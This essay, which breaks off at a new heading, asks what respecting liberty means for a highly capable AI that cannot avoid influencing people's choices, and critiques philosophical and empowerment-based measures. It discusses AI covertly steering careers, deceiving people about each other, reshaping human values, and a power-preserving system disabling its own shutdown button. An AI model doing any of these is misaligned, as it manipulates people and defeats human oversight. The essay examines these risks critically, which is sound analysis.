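# Individual liberty when influence on others' choices is unavoidable

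## Why a highly capable agent cannot leave other people's choices alone

In political philosophy, individual liberty concerns what people do to one another's choices. Locking a person in takes away some of her liberty, and most philosophers would say that threatening her does too. They disagree about what else does, but they mostly assume that the other party could have left her choices alone. That assumption fails for an agent that can predict how each of its options, including doing nothing, will change what people choose. Such an agent can't avoid influencing their choices, so it's unclear what respecting their liberty would require of it.

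In every example below, A is the highly capable agent and B is the person whose choices A affects. "Liberty" and "freedom" both mean B's social freedom, her freedom in relation to other agents. "Influence" means any effect, intended or not, that A's conduct has on how likely B is to choose one thing over another.

### The exchange of 2014

A short and rather good version of the problem appears in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's (2014) blog post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. Armstrong warned against letting a powerful AI search through possible future worlds for the one that human inspectors like best. Such a search would tend to find what he called a marketing world, which is superb at passing inspection and may well be terrible in other respects.

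A participant in the discussion under Armstrong's post observed that the more control an AI has over how a world's inhabitants look and behave, the better it can make that world look, so we should expect discreet and total control by default. Someone objected that such control is incompatible with liberty, an obvious thing to want in an ideal world, and was challenged to define liberty in code. One suggestion was to simulate the brain of a first-year philosophy student and forbid the AI from doing anything the simulated student thinks offends against liberty. A critic replied that defining "thinks" and "offends" is nearly the whole problem. Another participant wondered whether liberty might be like pornography, which people recognise when they see it but can't formally define.

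Is B free if A doesn't coerce B, but always knows what B will choose and can determine that choice by arranging facts in the world?

One commenter said that the question left out too much to be answered, and gave two cases to show why. In the first, A openly offers B a choice between a box with $5 in it and a box with $500,000 in it. A knows that B will take the $500,000, because B is close enough to a rational utility-maximiser (someone who always picks what she values most). A has arranged the facts that determine B's choice, but B doesn't seem any less free. In the second, B is deciding between plumbing and blogging, and A uses superhuman powers to make subtle changes to her surroundings, without her knowledge, so that she becomes a plumber. A has again arranged the facts and knows the result, but here A does seem to have infringed B's freedom. The commenter concluded that the answer depends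 at least on how transparent A is with B, and almost certainly on many other factors.

The boxes case and the career case differ in transparency, but also in what is at stake (a windfall in one, a working life in the other), in whether A relies on a preference B already has, and in whether A adds options or alters the ones she had. With so many differences, we can't tell from these two cases which one matters. Suppose A told B everything, including which advert it had moved and which bus it had delayed. The career case would then be about as transparent as the boxes case, but it is far from obvious that it would be acceptable. When someone asked for the difference in enough detail to define liberty safely, the commenter admitted that this was a hard problem and that nobody could yet do it.

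Another participant saw no difficulty and said that B is "serving" A, "very, very, very definitely". The participant argued that people manipulate one another all the time, and that we condemn manipulation as a violation of free choice even when a court would find neither the fraud nor the direct coercion needed to void a contract.

One reply objected that if an agent A is superintelligent, every decision it makes changes the probability that somebody will do something, possibly by a large amount, so A "cannot avoid being coercive, just because it's so knowledgeable". A commenter answered that it matters whether A is deliberately optimising people or people are just reacting to its optimising of the inanimate world, and judged side effects of the second kind both acceptable and unavoidable.

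A cannot avoid influencing other people's choices, but "coercive" is the wrong word for this influence. Coercion ordinarily means force or threats, which the original question had ruled out. The answer about the inanimate world also has a weakness, because A could carry out the whole career case by acting only on inanimate things: the advert, the bus and a leaking pipe in B's kitchen. So the word "inanimate" doesn't separate the innocent cases from the others, and the distinction depends entirely on the word "deliberately".

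### Speaking, waiting and staying silent

A can't avoid influencing B's choice, as a numerical example shows. Suppose B is torn between plumbing and blogging, and A knows of a plumbing apprenticeship nearby. A can tell her about it now, tell her in a month, or say nothing. B's chance of becoming a plumber is 0.8 if A tells her now, 0.5 if A waits and 0.3 if A says nothing. Otherwise she becomes a blogger.

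An A that knows none of these figures will mention the apprenticeship only if the subject comes up. Its effect on B is still as large as a knowing agent's would be, with a difference of 50 percentage points between speaking and staying silent. But the ignorant A chose an act without selecting its effect.

Once A knows that each act gives B a 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 chance of becoming a plumber, choosing an act also means choosing one of those chances. None of the options leaves B alone. Even silence, which looks modest, gives B a 0.7 chance of becoming a blogger, and A knows this. Waiting gives 0.5, which looks even-handed only because B is considering two careers. With three, even odds would be one in three. Her odds shouldn't be even anyway if she has wanted to be a plumber since she was nine.

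A could try handing the decision to chance. If it speaks with probability *p*, waits with probability *q* and stays silent with probability *r*, where the three add up to 1, then

P(plumber) = 0.8*p* + 0.5*q* + 0.3*r*

With equal chances this comes to about 0.53. Every mixture gives a result from 0.3 to 0.8, and A can work out each one in advance, so the dice give A more acts to choose from but no neutral one. Asking B what she would like may be a good idea for other reasons, but it isn't neutral either, since asking "would you like to hear about a plumbing apprenticeship?" is nearly the same as telling her about it. A could refuse to make the prediction, but it would then be the ignorant A again, with the same effect on B and no way to notice if that effect was a disaster.

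An agent can foresee how it will influence someone's choice without acting for the sake of that influence. Suppose B asks A about local apprenticeships, and A predicts that its answer will give her a 0.8 probability of becoming a plumber. If A answers because it answers questions honestly, and would have done so whatever it predicted, the influence is only foreseen. If A answers because it wants her to become a plumber, it is steering her, because it selects the influence for the choice it will lead her to make. B may hear the same sentence in both cases, and the probability is the same.

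### Foresight, size and the missing neutral act

Three conditions produce the problem together. A foresees the effects of its acts, the effects are large, and no available act is neutral.

Ordinary life usually lacks at least one of these conditions. People who hold up a queue alter strangers' days without knowing what will follow. Someone might know that saying "good morning" makes the neighbour one ten-thousandth more likely to buy bread, but can sensibly ignore so small an effect. A salesman who could talk B into buying a car foresees a large effect, but he can choose not to visit her. Parents and doctors sometimes meet all the conditions at once, as does, in a small way, anyone who has to decide the order of dishes on a menu, but they meet them for only a few people and a few choices. A highly capable A would meet them for a great many people most of the time.

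The commenter who attributed the problem to A's knowledge was only partly right. The problem also depends on A's ability to act, because a perfect predictor with no means of acting influences nobody.

The easiest condition to dispute is that A has no neutral act available, since silence arguably leaves B where she would have been had A never existed. That objection seems fair if A arrived this morning, but it is much less convincing if B has consulted A for years, or if A runs the website where apprenticeships appear. A's earlier conduct is then part of the reason her chance is 0.3, and she may well take its silence as a judgment on plumbing.

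A similar problem came up in the 2014 exchange, when one participant remarked that many people want really powerful optimisers to do absolutely nothing. Suppose such an optimiser, A, cares about human liberty and removes itself for that reason. Other people may then build AIs that don't care about liberty. A could act to prevent this, but effective prevention would itself encroach on liberty, probably in a major way. One participant thought that A might conclude that liberty was a lost cause in the long run, and still prefer to let people have a few more years of it before the next AI came along. That may be the right decision, but A would still be knowingly deciding what happens to everyone's choices.

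### Three ideas of liberty

Whether any of this makes B unfree depends on what freedom is, and three ideas dominate the discussion.

Negative liberty is the absence of obstruction by other people. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* made the term standard, understood it as the area within which a person can act without others getting in her way. A interferes with B's negative liberty by removing one of her options, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it, though philosophers differ on how much of this to count. The two-box case raises no difficulty, since A only added to B's options. The career case is awkward because it's hard to say what A obstructed if both careers stayed open to B throughout, on the same terms.

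A person is autonomous, or self-governing, to the extent that she lives by her own values and motives and reaches decisions by her own thinking. Autonomy is close to what Berlin called positive liberty, the condition of being one's own master. A person can have autonomy or negative liberty without the other. A prisoner may still think for herself, while someone under hypnosis may have every option open to her and still not be directing her own life. The career case looks worse for A when we consider autonomy, because it is at least doubtful whose decision it was to go into plumbing.

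Philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, defend an idea of freedom as non-domination. B is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with her at will and she has no adequate control over that power, even if they never use it. The traditional example is the slave of a kindly master. One of the 2014 commenters asked whether people would mind a good tyrant, and whether democracy and the separation of powers are mostly defences against bad ones. A republican thinks people should mind a good tyrant too. On this view, A may dominate B in the two-box case even though it only offers her money, because an A that could rearrange her whole life tomorrow already has that power when it makes the offer.

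### The argument step by step

We can now state the worry from 2014 as an argument. Lines 4 and 11 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. Each disputed premise is followed by the view that leads people to reject it.

1. A has to do something, if only nothing, and for each act open to it A can foresee how likely B is to choose each option.
2. Those likelihoods differ widely from act to act. *Rejected, for small differences, on the view that only strong influence matters.*
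3. None of the acts counts as leaving B's choice alone. *Rejected on the view that some baseline, a situation with which to compare A's conduct, can show which acts change nothing.*
4. So whatever A does, it knowingly sets the odds of B's choice.
5. Odds that an agent knowingly sets make a person unfree, although the same odds would not if luck or the weather had set them. *Rejected on the view that being shaped by an agent is no different from being shaped by circumstance.*
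6. This holds even if all her options stay open at the same price. *Rejected on the view that liberty consists in open options.*
7. It holds even if the agent doesn't act for the sake of the choice she will make. *Rejected on the view that only deliberate steering counts.*
8. It holds whether the agent works openly, through her reasoning, or secretly, around it. *Rejected on the view that the means of influence decide the matter.*
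9. It holds even if the choice is, on reflection, authentically hers. *Rejected on the view that freedom is authorship of one's own choices.*
10. It holds even if she has adequate control over the agent's power. *Rejected on the view that freedom is non-domination.*
11. So whatever A does, B is unfree.

The last line uses "unfree" rather than "less free" because speaking and silence can't each leave B less free than the other. "Less free" requires a baseline, and the premise about leaving B alone rules out the obvious one.

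The conclusion cannot guide A, because if A infringes B's liberty whatever it does, concern for her liberty gives it no reason to prefer any one of speaking, waiting or staying silent to the others. The conclusion also puts the offer of $500,000 in the same class as secretly managing someone's career, which is hard to believe. These are good reasons to reject at least one premise, and one can consistently reject several.

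Rejecting a premise doesn't always avoid the conclusion that B is unfree, though. Republicans deny that A makes B unfree just by knowingly setting the odds, provided B has proper control over A. But if B lacks that control, they still consider her unfree because of A's power, even if A has never shifted her odds.

### Why determinism is a separate question

None of this depends on whether prior causes fix human choices. If determinism is true, prior causes fixed B's choice of the $500,000 just as firmly as they fixed her choice of plumbing. The two cases still look different, so the difference must lie in something other than whether the choice was determined. A would be no better off if determinism were false. In the apprenticeship example, B's choice is a matter of chance throughout, and A still can't find a neutral act. Whether manipulation undermines free will in the metaphysical sense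 is a further question.

One of the 2014 commenters thought that any attempt to define liberty objectively must lead back to free will, which the commenter considered an illusion. Another answered that nobody needs a position on free will to see that people in New Zealand have more liberty than people in North Korea, where the government intervenes in people's lives and restricts what they can read and whom they can talk to. That seems right. The objector then raised a harder comparison between a comfortable middle-class person in Iran, Russia or China and a Westerner of similar means, and doubted that everyone would agree on a single measure of who had more liberty. This is a fair doubt, but it concerns how to weigh one freedom against another, not free will. For instance, a country might have little freedom of the press and a great deal of freedom to own guns. The reply proposed asking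 many informed people what it would take for them to give up each freedom, the way health economists find out how much people value a year of life with sight compared with a year without it.

### Why "total freedom" is no usable target

Telling A to make B as free as possible would not replace these distinctions. One participant called total freedom an incoherent goal, because the only way to secure it would be to make sure that nothing ever happens, so that every future stayed available and nobody ever chose one. Another objected that there is no reason to think the status quo maximises the number of available futures, since choosing closes some avenues and opens others. The objection is sound. If B takes up plumbing, she may give up the blog, but in ten years she could run her own firm, which she couldn't have done if she had never decided. Freezing the world would therefore fail even as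 a way of keeping options open, and it would defeat the purpose of having options, which is presumably to choose one sometimes.

Freedom from all influence is no better a goal. B's odds depend on what the people around her do, so to protect her from every such effect, A would have to control all of them or isolate her from them.

The participant who called total freedom incoherent also proposed a more modest goal, to "avoid having other agenty things optimize me (for their preferences (unilaterally))". With the qualifications in brackets, this standard allows A to tell B about the apprenticeship when she asks, but not to time the news to get itself a plumber. It leaves open whether A may time the news for B's own good, as B herself would judge it, without asking her. The participant said opinions were mixed on that, and also on people who voluntarily bind themselves to someone else's preferences,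 for instance by marrying.

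## Liberty as the options that remain open

The standard proposed in 2014 depends on what A is trying to do. One can instead judge B's freedom only by what she can still do, whatever A's aims. On this view, if plumbing and blogging are both open to B on the same terms as before, she is as free as she was, however cleverly A has steered her towards one of them. Someone who holds this view can accept that A always knowingly sets the odds of B's choice and still deny that this makes her unfree.

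Counting B's options regardless of what she wants means that A can't make her count as freer just by changing her desires. If B were free as long as nobody stopped her from doing what she wanted, a jailer could free her by making her fond of the cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the standard example of a perfectly contented slave, who can satisfy every desire she has. To avoid calling her free, defenders of negative liberty tend to say that freedom is the absence of prevention from doing whatever one *might* want to do. This is mostly a point of logic with a human slave-owner, but it's a practical danger with A, because A may find it easier to change what B wants than to give her more options. If we told A to make sure that people can do what they want, we should expect A to make some of them content with very few options.

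Defining liberty as the options that remain open also means that nobody has to inspect B's mind. We can tell whether she is free to blog by checking whether anyone would stop her, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether blogging is a worthwhile way to live. If A had to certify B's desires as truly hers before respecting them, it would need to examine them closely, and presumably it would need a policy for the ones that failed. Berlin worried about rulers who bully people in the name of their "real" selves, and an A with that knowledge and policy could do the same.

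A can also follow this view in practice. Telling B about the apprenticeship now, waiting a month to tell her, and saying nothing all leave both careers open, so each respects her liberty. A can then choose among them on other grounds, such as honesty or her welfare.

### Prevention and the measure of freedom

The philosopher Hillel Steiner (1975) defended one of the purest versions of this view in *Individual Liberty*. He held that a person is unfree to do something only if another person makes it impossible for her. She is unfree to leave her house if a neighbour locks her in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks the door. Steiner holds that threats and offers do not reduce her liberty, because they change what she would rather do, not what she can do.

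Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), turned prevention into a quantity, which he called overall freedom. He measures it over combinations of actions, because single actions can mislead. If the park and the beach are far away in opposite directions, B may be free to visit either today without being free to visit both. Each combination counts according to how probable it is that other people would leave B unhindered if she tried it. Carter also measures actions by their physical extent, so that the total doesn't depend on how finely someone describes them. Leaving that out, and simplifying a good deal, B's overall freedom is

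F = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of combinations and each *p* is the probability that nobody would stop her if she tried that one.

In the career case, B can combine plumbing and blogging in four ways: plumbing only, blogging only, both, or neither. Nobody would stop her from pursuing any of these combinations, so every *p* is 1 and F is 1. F stays at 1 even when A has made it 99% likely that she will choose plumbing, because F depends on what would happen if she tried to blog, not on how likely she is to try. If A had instead arranged to block her half the time she tried to blog, *p* would drop to 0.5 for the two combinations that include blogging, and F would drop to 0.75.

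In the two-box case, A has only added to B's options, so B's freedom increases. A's certainty that B will take the $500,000 doesn't change this, since nobody would stop B from taking the $5.

In the career case, A did prevent a few things. A delayed a bus, so B couldn't be in town by nine, and moved an advert, so she couldn't read it where it used to hang. B's overall freedom, on Carter's measure, would therefore fall slightly, but it would fall just as much if A had delayed the bus for a reason unconnected with her career. A could even offset this loss by adding a faster bus in the afternoon, and B's overall freedom might then rise on the same day that A led her to become a plumber.

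### What defenders say about the career case

A defender of this view can accept that B is free and say that A has wronged her in some other way, perhaps by deceiving her or by treating her as something to be arranged. This reply has some merit. Someone who reads B's diary wrongs her without closing off any of her options, and we gain nothing by calling every wrong a loss of liberty. But if A's only instruction were to protect liberty in this sense, A would have no reason not to run everybody's career.

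Several defenders of negative liberty have been unwilling to go that far, and Michael Garnett (2022) collects their statements in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*. Kristján Kristjánsson sees no morally relevant difference between locking a man out of a room and hypnotising him into staying away from it. Carter holds that forcible hypnosis and brainwashing can greatly reduce freedom. Matthew Kramer, who defends a view close to Carter's, argues that people who take control of someone's mind and decide for her in favour of some courses of action rule out the others.

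Garnett has a good argument that a theory based only on prevention can't deliver this. In his example, A secretly puts a chip in B's brain that can strengthen or weaken her motives. B was 99% likely to do *x*, but A activates the chip, which makes her 99% likely to do *y*, and she does *y*. A supremely virtuous person is just as unlikely to do anything wicked as B now is to do *x*. Prevention theorists must say that the virtuous person is free to be wicked, because wanting to do one thing doesn't stop anyone from doing another. Garnett calls this commitment "preference neutrality". Prevention theorists can't easily give it up, because it also kept the contented slave from counting as free. So if B's new motive is no stronger than the virtuous person's, they have to say that B is still free to do *x*.

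One could reply that B's motive counts as an obstacle because somebody else put it there. Garnett answers that if a light breeze doesn't hold B back, it doesn't matter whether it came from the weather or from a person with a fan. The reply also implies that A creates an obstacle by giving B good reasons that change her motives, but nobody thinks such persuasion prevents her from doing otherwise.

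The career case is harder still for the defenders, since A never touches B's brain. Her reasoning works as it always did, on surroundings that A has tidied beforehand. (If A would physically stop her from blogging as a last resort, Carter's measure would already be lower, because she would be less likely to succeed if she tried.)

Kramer's treatment of ignorance helps a little. He thinks not knowing how to do something reduces freedom in proportion to how hard the ignorance is to overcome. A prisoner who doesn't know the code of a combination lock may be unfree to open it. But in one of his examples, Kathy sits in a shed she wrongly believes is locked. She is free to leave because she only has to turn the knob. So if A hid a well-paid writing job so thoroughly that B couldn't have found it by looking, a follower of Kramer could say that A had reduced B's freedom. If A left the job on the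 first page of the listings and arranged for B never to look, B would still be free to find it, just as Kathy is free to leave.

Sætra and Mills (2022) propose a more drastic repair in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*. They keep negative liberty but define it as acting on one's will, provided that the will has formed without interference for which other people are morally responsible. They count "subversion of the will", changing what someone wants without her realising it, as such interference, so the career case directly counts as a violation of liberty. But B's options no longer determine whether she is free, and the definition needs a theory of which influences subvert a will and which merely inform it.

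### Miller and the obstacles that nobody removed

The phrase "morally responsible" comes from an older dispute about which obstacles limit freedom. Steiner and Kramer think that B is unfree to do something whenever another person's action makes her unable to do it. David Miller argued in *Constraints on freedom* (1983) that an obstacle limits her freedom when someone else is morally responsible for it.

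Suppose B is working late in a storeroom. If a colleague knowingly locks her in, she is unfree on both views. If the wind slams the door and jams the lock, both views count her as merely unable to leave. Now suppose the wind traps her in the same way, but the caretaker, whose job is to check the storeroom at seven, goes home without checking. He didn't cause her to be stuck, but he is responsible for her still being there at eight, so from then on she is unfree in Miller's sense. That fits the way people complain about neglect. But on Miller's view, we need to know what the caretaker owed her before we can say whether she is free, so people with different moral views may disagree about who is unfree. They could largely avoid that disagreement on Steiner's view.

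If A were in the caretaker's place, it would have foreseen the gust, would know B is inside, and could have the door open in a minute. It would also have foreseen the snowdrift and could have sent a plough. It could have prevented her flat tyre, had her illness diagnosed a year earlier, or found a backer for the bakery that would have hired her. If A is responsible for every obstacle it foresees and could remove, then almost every misfortune B suffers makes her unfree. Treating freedom as a relation between people was meant to separate being unfree from being unable, but now only the few obstacles that even A can't remove would leave her unable rather than unfree. To avoid all this responsibility, A would have to manage everyone's surroundings constantly, which would be very like the career case, but with better intentions.

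Miller's view doesn't require this, because foresight and ability need not be enough to make someone responsible. But something has to limit A's responsibility, and some of the available limits are better than others.

We could hold A responsible only for obstacles that it caused. This clears A of blame for the wind, but it also means that A could hear B hammering on the door all night and do nothing without reducing her liberty. It also narrows A's responsibility less than one might expect if A runs the buses, the adverts and the locks, because A then helps cause most of the obstacles that people meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a recent suggestion that if responsibility just means having to answer for what one does, people can be asked to answer for every obstacle they cause, which makes the causal and moral views equivalent. A would then have to answer for a great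 many obstacles.

Holding A responsible only for obstacles it intended is too lenient. A colleague who locks the storeroom without checking whether B is inside has surely interfered with B, and Sætra and Mills accept that interference can happen through negligence. If A foresaw everything but intended very little, it would be excused for nearly every obstacle it created. Purpose may matter more when A steers B's choices, as it did for Friedrich Hayek, who thought of coercion as making one person serve another's ends.

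Another limit is how much the help demands of the helper. We blame people for not making easy rescues but not for refusing to ruin themselves, and that standard works well enough for the caretaker. But almost any single rescue is easy for A, and only making all of them is hard, so the test has to compare whole patterns of help. We might say that B is unfree to take up an apprenticeship only if A could foreseeably have brought about a better overall distribution of freedom in which she had that option. If two people apply for one place, the one who misses out is then not unfree, provided that no better distribution was available. This seems fair, but it requires us to rank distributions, and an A with great powers could usually bring about a better one.

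The remaining limit is duty, which is closest to Miller's own approach. A is responsible for the obstacles it had a duty to prevent or remove, as the caretaker was. If A runs the website that lists apprenticeships, it must list them accurately, but it isn't responsible for the snow. This is probably the most workable limit, but somebody has to assign A its duties, and if they assign too few, a lot of preventable misery will count as bad luck. The duty also can't simply be to avoid leaving people unfree, since that would make the definition circular.

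None of these limits deals with the career case. A is plainly responsible for B's becoming a plumber, and under any of these tests except perhaps cost, it would be responsible for an obstacle it deliberately put in her way. But Miller's condition determines only who is responsible for an obstacle once there is one, and A only gave B a reason to prefer plumbing. Garnett's point about the breeze applies here too.

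### Counting options

Economists and computer scientists have given exact definitions of freedom and related ideas, and a definition of that kind is what the participants in 2014 were asking for. The simplest is to count. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting follows from three axioms about which sets of options give a person more freedom:

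- Any two sets with only one option give the same freedom, namely none.
- A set of two different options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

The derivation starts from the axiom about single options, by which {plumber} ties with {blogger}. If we add "electrician" to both, {plumber, electrician} ties with {blogger, electrician}. Swapping one option at a time like this can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size tie. And since {plumber, blogger} ranks above {plumber}, adding the same options to both shows that a set with one more option always ranks above the smaller set. If the ranking is transitive, it must therefore rank sets by their number of options.

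Pattanaik and Xu were uneasy about simply counting options. Someone who owns a red car gains little freedom of choice from also getting a blue one, and more from a train service, but either addition raises the count by one. Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three terrible options shouldn't count as equal to a choice among three excellent ones. In the two-box case, counting also treats B's choice between $5 and $500,000 as equal to a choice between $5 and $6.

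The natural fix for that is to take preferences into account, but if the measure uses B's actual preferences, A can change B's measured freedom by changing what she likes. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person might have, which A can't change by influencing B. For the same reason, the measure stays the same in the career case, where a reasonable person might prefer either career and B has two options throughout.

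### Sen's decisiveness condition

Sen had approached liberty differently in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His question was whether a rule for turning everyone's preferences into a single social ranking can leave each person a private sphere. His condition of liberalism requires that each person be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives. Let *x* and *y* be two states of the world that are identical except that B is a plumber in *x* and a blogger in *y*. If B is decisive over the pair, society must rank *x* above *y* whenever she prefers *x*, and *y* above *x* whenever she prefers *y*, whatever anyone else thinks. (Sen's famous result is that even a weak form of this, for just two people, can conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers.)

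This protection stops A from overriding B because a majority would like more plumbers, or because A knows that B would earn more. It also holds for every preference B might have, so it seems that it should prevent manipulation.

The condition takes B's preferences as given, so it doesn't limit A's influence over them. In the career case, A causes B to prefer *x*, and society then ranks *x* above *y* because she prefers it. If she had come to prefer blogging, *y* would have ranked higher. Her preference determined the ranking, but A chose which preference she would have. A could obey the condition throughout B's life while choosing her job, her friends and the colour of her walls in this way.

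### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It comes from information theory. The mutual information between B's action *a* and the later state of the world *s* is

I(*a*; *s*) = H(*s*) − H(*s* | *a*)

where H(*s*) measures in bits how uncertain the later state is, and H(*s* | *a*) how uncertain it remains once we know what B did. If her actions make no difference, the two terms are equal and the information is zero. Empowerment is the largest value that I(*a*; *s*) can take over all the probability distributions that B's actions could have.

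Suppose B can take a plumbing course or start a blog, and each leads with certainty to a different career. Her action then determines her career, so H(*s* | *a*) is 0. H(*s*) is largest, at 1 bit, when she is equally likely to do either. Her empowerment is therefore 1 bit, as it is for anyone with two actions that lead with certainty to different outcomes.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum, which replaces the way B will actually choose with whichever way of choosing gives the highest figure. The table compares this maximum with the information B's choice carries when she chooses with the probabilities A has given her.

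| What A does | B's chance of becoming a plumber | Number of options | Empowerment | Information at B's actual odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her about the apprenticeship now | 0.8 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Waits a month | 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Says nothing | 0.3 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Arranges her surroundings in secret | 0.99 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |

The last column doesn't fix the problem, because the information in B's choice measures how predictable she is, not who made her so. It drops sharply in the career case, but it would drop just as sharply if B were 99% likely to become a plumber because she had wanted to be one since she was nine. In the two-box case it would be close to zero. An A that maximised it would try to keep B undecided.

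### Machines that protect people's options

Empowerment has practical appeal for people who build AI systems because an assistant can increase it without knowing what anyone wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this idea. In one experiment, a simulated human stood in a small grid, hemmed in by blocks that only an assistant could move, and the assistant didn't know where the human was heading. *AvE* compared an assistant that guessed the human's goal with one that increased the human's empowerment. With the human trapped in the centre and only two candidate goals, the guessing assistant succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't among the candidates, its success rate fell to 55%. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal, and the human then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant nothing more to learn from. The empowerment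 assistant succeeded every time, though it took 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues also found that people landed a simulated spacecraft better with the help of an assistant trained on an approximation of empowerment that is easier to compute. This gives some support to the idea of removing obstacles for a person instead of steering her. But the assistant in these tests had no way of changing people's goals, and A would have one. Du and colleagues note that the distribution used to compute empowerment "never generates the behavior directly". That is harmless when someone is trying to get past a block, but it is also why the measure fails to rule out the career case.

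An assistant that protects one person's options can take away another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander whose actions lead to different later states when no assistant is present. Once an assistant has learned to help someone else, those actions all lead to the same state.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to do better on both counts. They measure a person's power by how many goals she could reach, and how reliably:

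W = log₂(*V*₁^ζ + *V*₂^ζ + … + *V*ₙ^ζ)

Here *V*₁ is the probability that B would reach goal 1 if that were her goal, and so on for the others. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable outcomes count for more. If B can reach either of two goals for certain, W is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, and so can reach each of four outcomes with probability ½, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and W is zero. The system does not estimate which goal she has.

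The main improvement over empowerment is that the probabilities come from a model of how B would behave, including her mistakes. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer her as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's system stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks the right action for her goal, because with more options she would make so many mistakes that her power would fall. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the limit is about six options.

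They also protect people who have little power. In the simplest version, each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total that the system tries to raise. Taking away B's last choice between two options lowers her W from 1 bit to 0 and reduces the total by half a point. Giving more power to one other person who starts with 1 bit always adds less than half a point, so it can't make up for B's loss. Giving more power to two such people could, unless the designers choose a stricter setting.

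In a small grid world, a system trained on this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and then got out of the human's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But Heitzig and Potham expect that a system that considered itself useful would generally disable a button for destroying it. It would take this option away from people because, if they used it, they would permanently lose the power that the system's help gave them.

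### What the newer measures repair

In the career case, the new measure differs from empowerment when A steers B by confusing her. Suppose B would certainly become a plumber if she wanted to, but A has made her surroundings so confusing that she would succeed in becoming a blogger only 60% of the time if she wanted that. Then W = log₂(1 + 0.36), or about 0.44 bits, so A has taken away more than half her power. Her empowerment would remain at 1 bit if some course of action would still make her a blogger for certain.

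But A can leave B perfectly able to reach either goal and still make her want to be a plumber. Both probabilities are then 1, and W is 1 bit, whichever goal she has and however she came by it. This is deliberate. In their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a very similar formula from axioms. One axiom, called neutrality, requires that B's power depend only on how well she can reach her possible goals, not on which goals they are. This is a mathematical form of Garnett's preference neutrality. It has the same merit, since A gains nothing by making B want less, but it also fails to penalize the same steering.

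Heitzig and Potham concede that manipulation may emerge in another form. Suppose B and her neighbour both need a flood wall, and each would stop building if she knew that the other would carry on regardless. A could tell each of them, falsely, that the other will stop as soon as she does. Both stay dry and can pursue more goals than before, so their measured power rises. Heitzig and Potham think it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. That is too relaxed, because the measure isn't good enough to establish that these exceptions are acceptable. The penalty they suggest for giving people false beliefs about how others will behave would deal with the flood wall case, but A could still steer B into becoming a plumber without telling her anything false about other people.

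The 2026 paper also raises the possibility of letting the system learn people's actual goals and weight the sum accordingly. This would make the assistant more useful, but it would protect liberty less well. If plumbing is easier for B to reach than blogging, A could raise B's power by making her want to be a plumber. This brings back the problem of the contented slave, who counts as free because he has come to want only what he can have.

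In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an intent-aligned AI system, meaning one that does what people want it to do, will tend to change what people want, because that can be the easiest way to satisfy them. The measures above don't address this problem. The paper concludes that preserving human agency has to be a separate objective, which the system can't trade for satisfaction. In the simulations, the AI only made truthful, non-coercive recommendations to agents that learned from experience. Chance biases in the recommendations could still grow. Where the AI could affect the agents' values, it changed them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The agents were simple, so the figures may not carry over to people.

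They also suggest that an AI could be said to pre-empt someone's agency if it predicts her choices accurately enough, say more than 30% of the time. This can't be right, because A can predict almost perfectly that B will choose the $500,000, as could anyone else, without pre-empting B's agency.

Their proposed remedy, a hard-coded limit on how far an AI may influence people's values, is more promising because it at least addresses what A does in the career case. But a limit on influence needs a baseline. Whether A tells B about the apprenticeship or stays silent changes her chance of becoming a plumber by 50 percentage points, so a strict limit would forbid whichever option isn't the baseline.

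## Drawing the line at deliberate steering

One way to do without a baseline is to look at why A acts rather than how much A influences B. On this view, B is unfree when A chooses its actions to get her to make a particular choice, but free when she merely reacts to something A does for other reasons.

Suppose A wants B to be a plumber, and holds back the apprenticeship listing until a wet Monday when it knows she will be sick of her blog. A has steered her, so she is unfree. She would have been free if A had listed the apprenticeship along with all the others, even if her chance of becoming a plumber had been the same. B is clearly unfree in the career case too, because A moves the advert and delays the bus purely for their effect on her. Defenders of negative liberty struggled to identify an option that A had closed off, but this account doesn't need one.

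The two-box case is more difficult. If A put $500,000 in a box so that B would choose that box, A acted in order to produce B's choice, so B should count as unfree. By the same reasoning, an employer steers people by paying wages, and a friend steers B by giving her good reasons to see a doctor. So the line needs qualifying. Under the standard proposed in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, only agents that optimise people "for their preferences (unilaterally)" are objectionable. The employer doesn't act unilaterally, because the workers agree to the deal, and the friend is acting for B's health rather than for the friend's own preferences.

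A salesman who talks B into buying a good boiler to earn his commission is harder to excuse, because he is steering her to suit his own preferences. Yet if everything he told her was true, few people would call her unfree. To excuse him, we would have to draw the line according to how he influenced her, instead of at deliberate steering.

### The cafeteria

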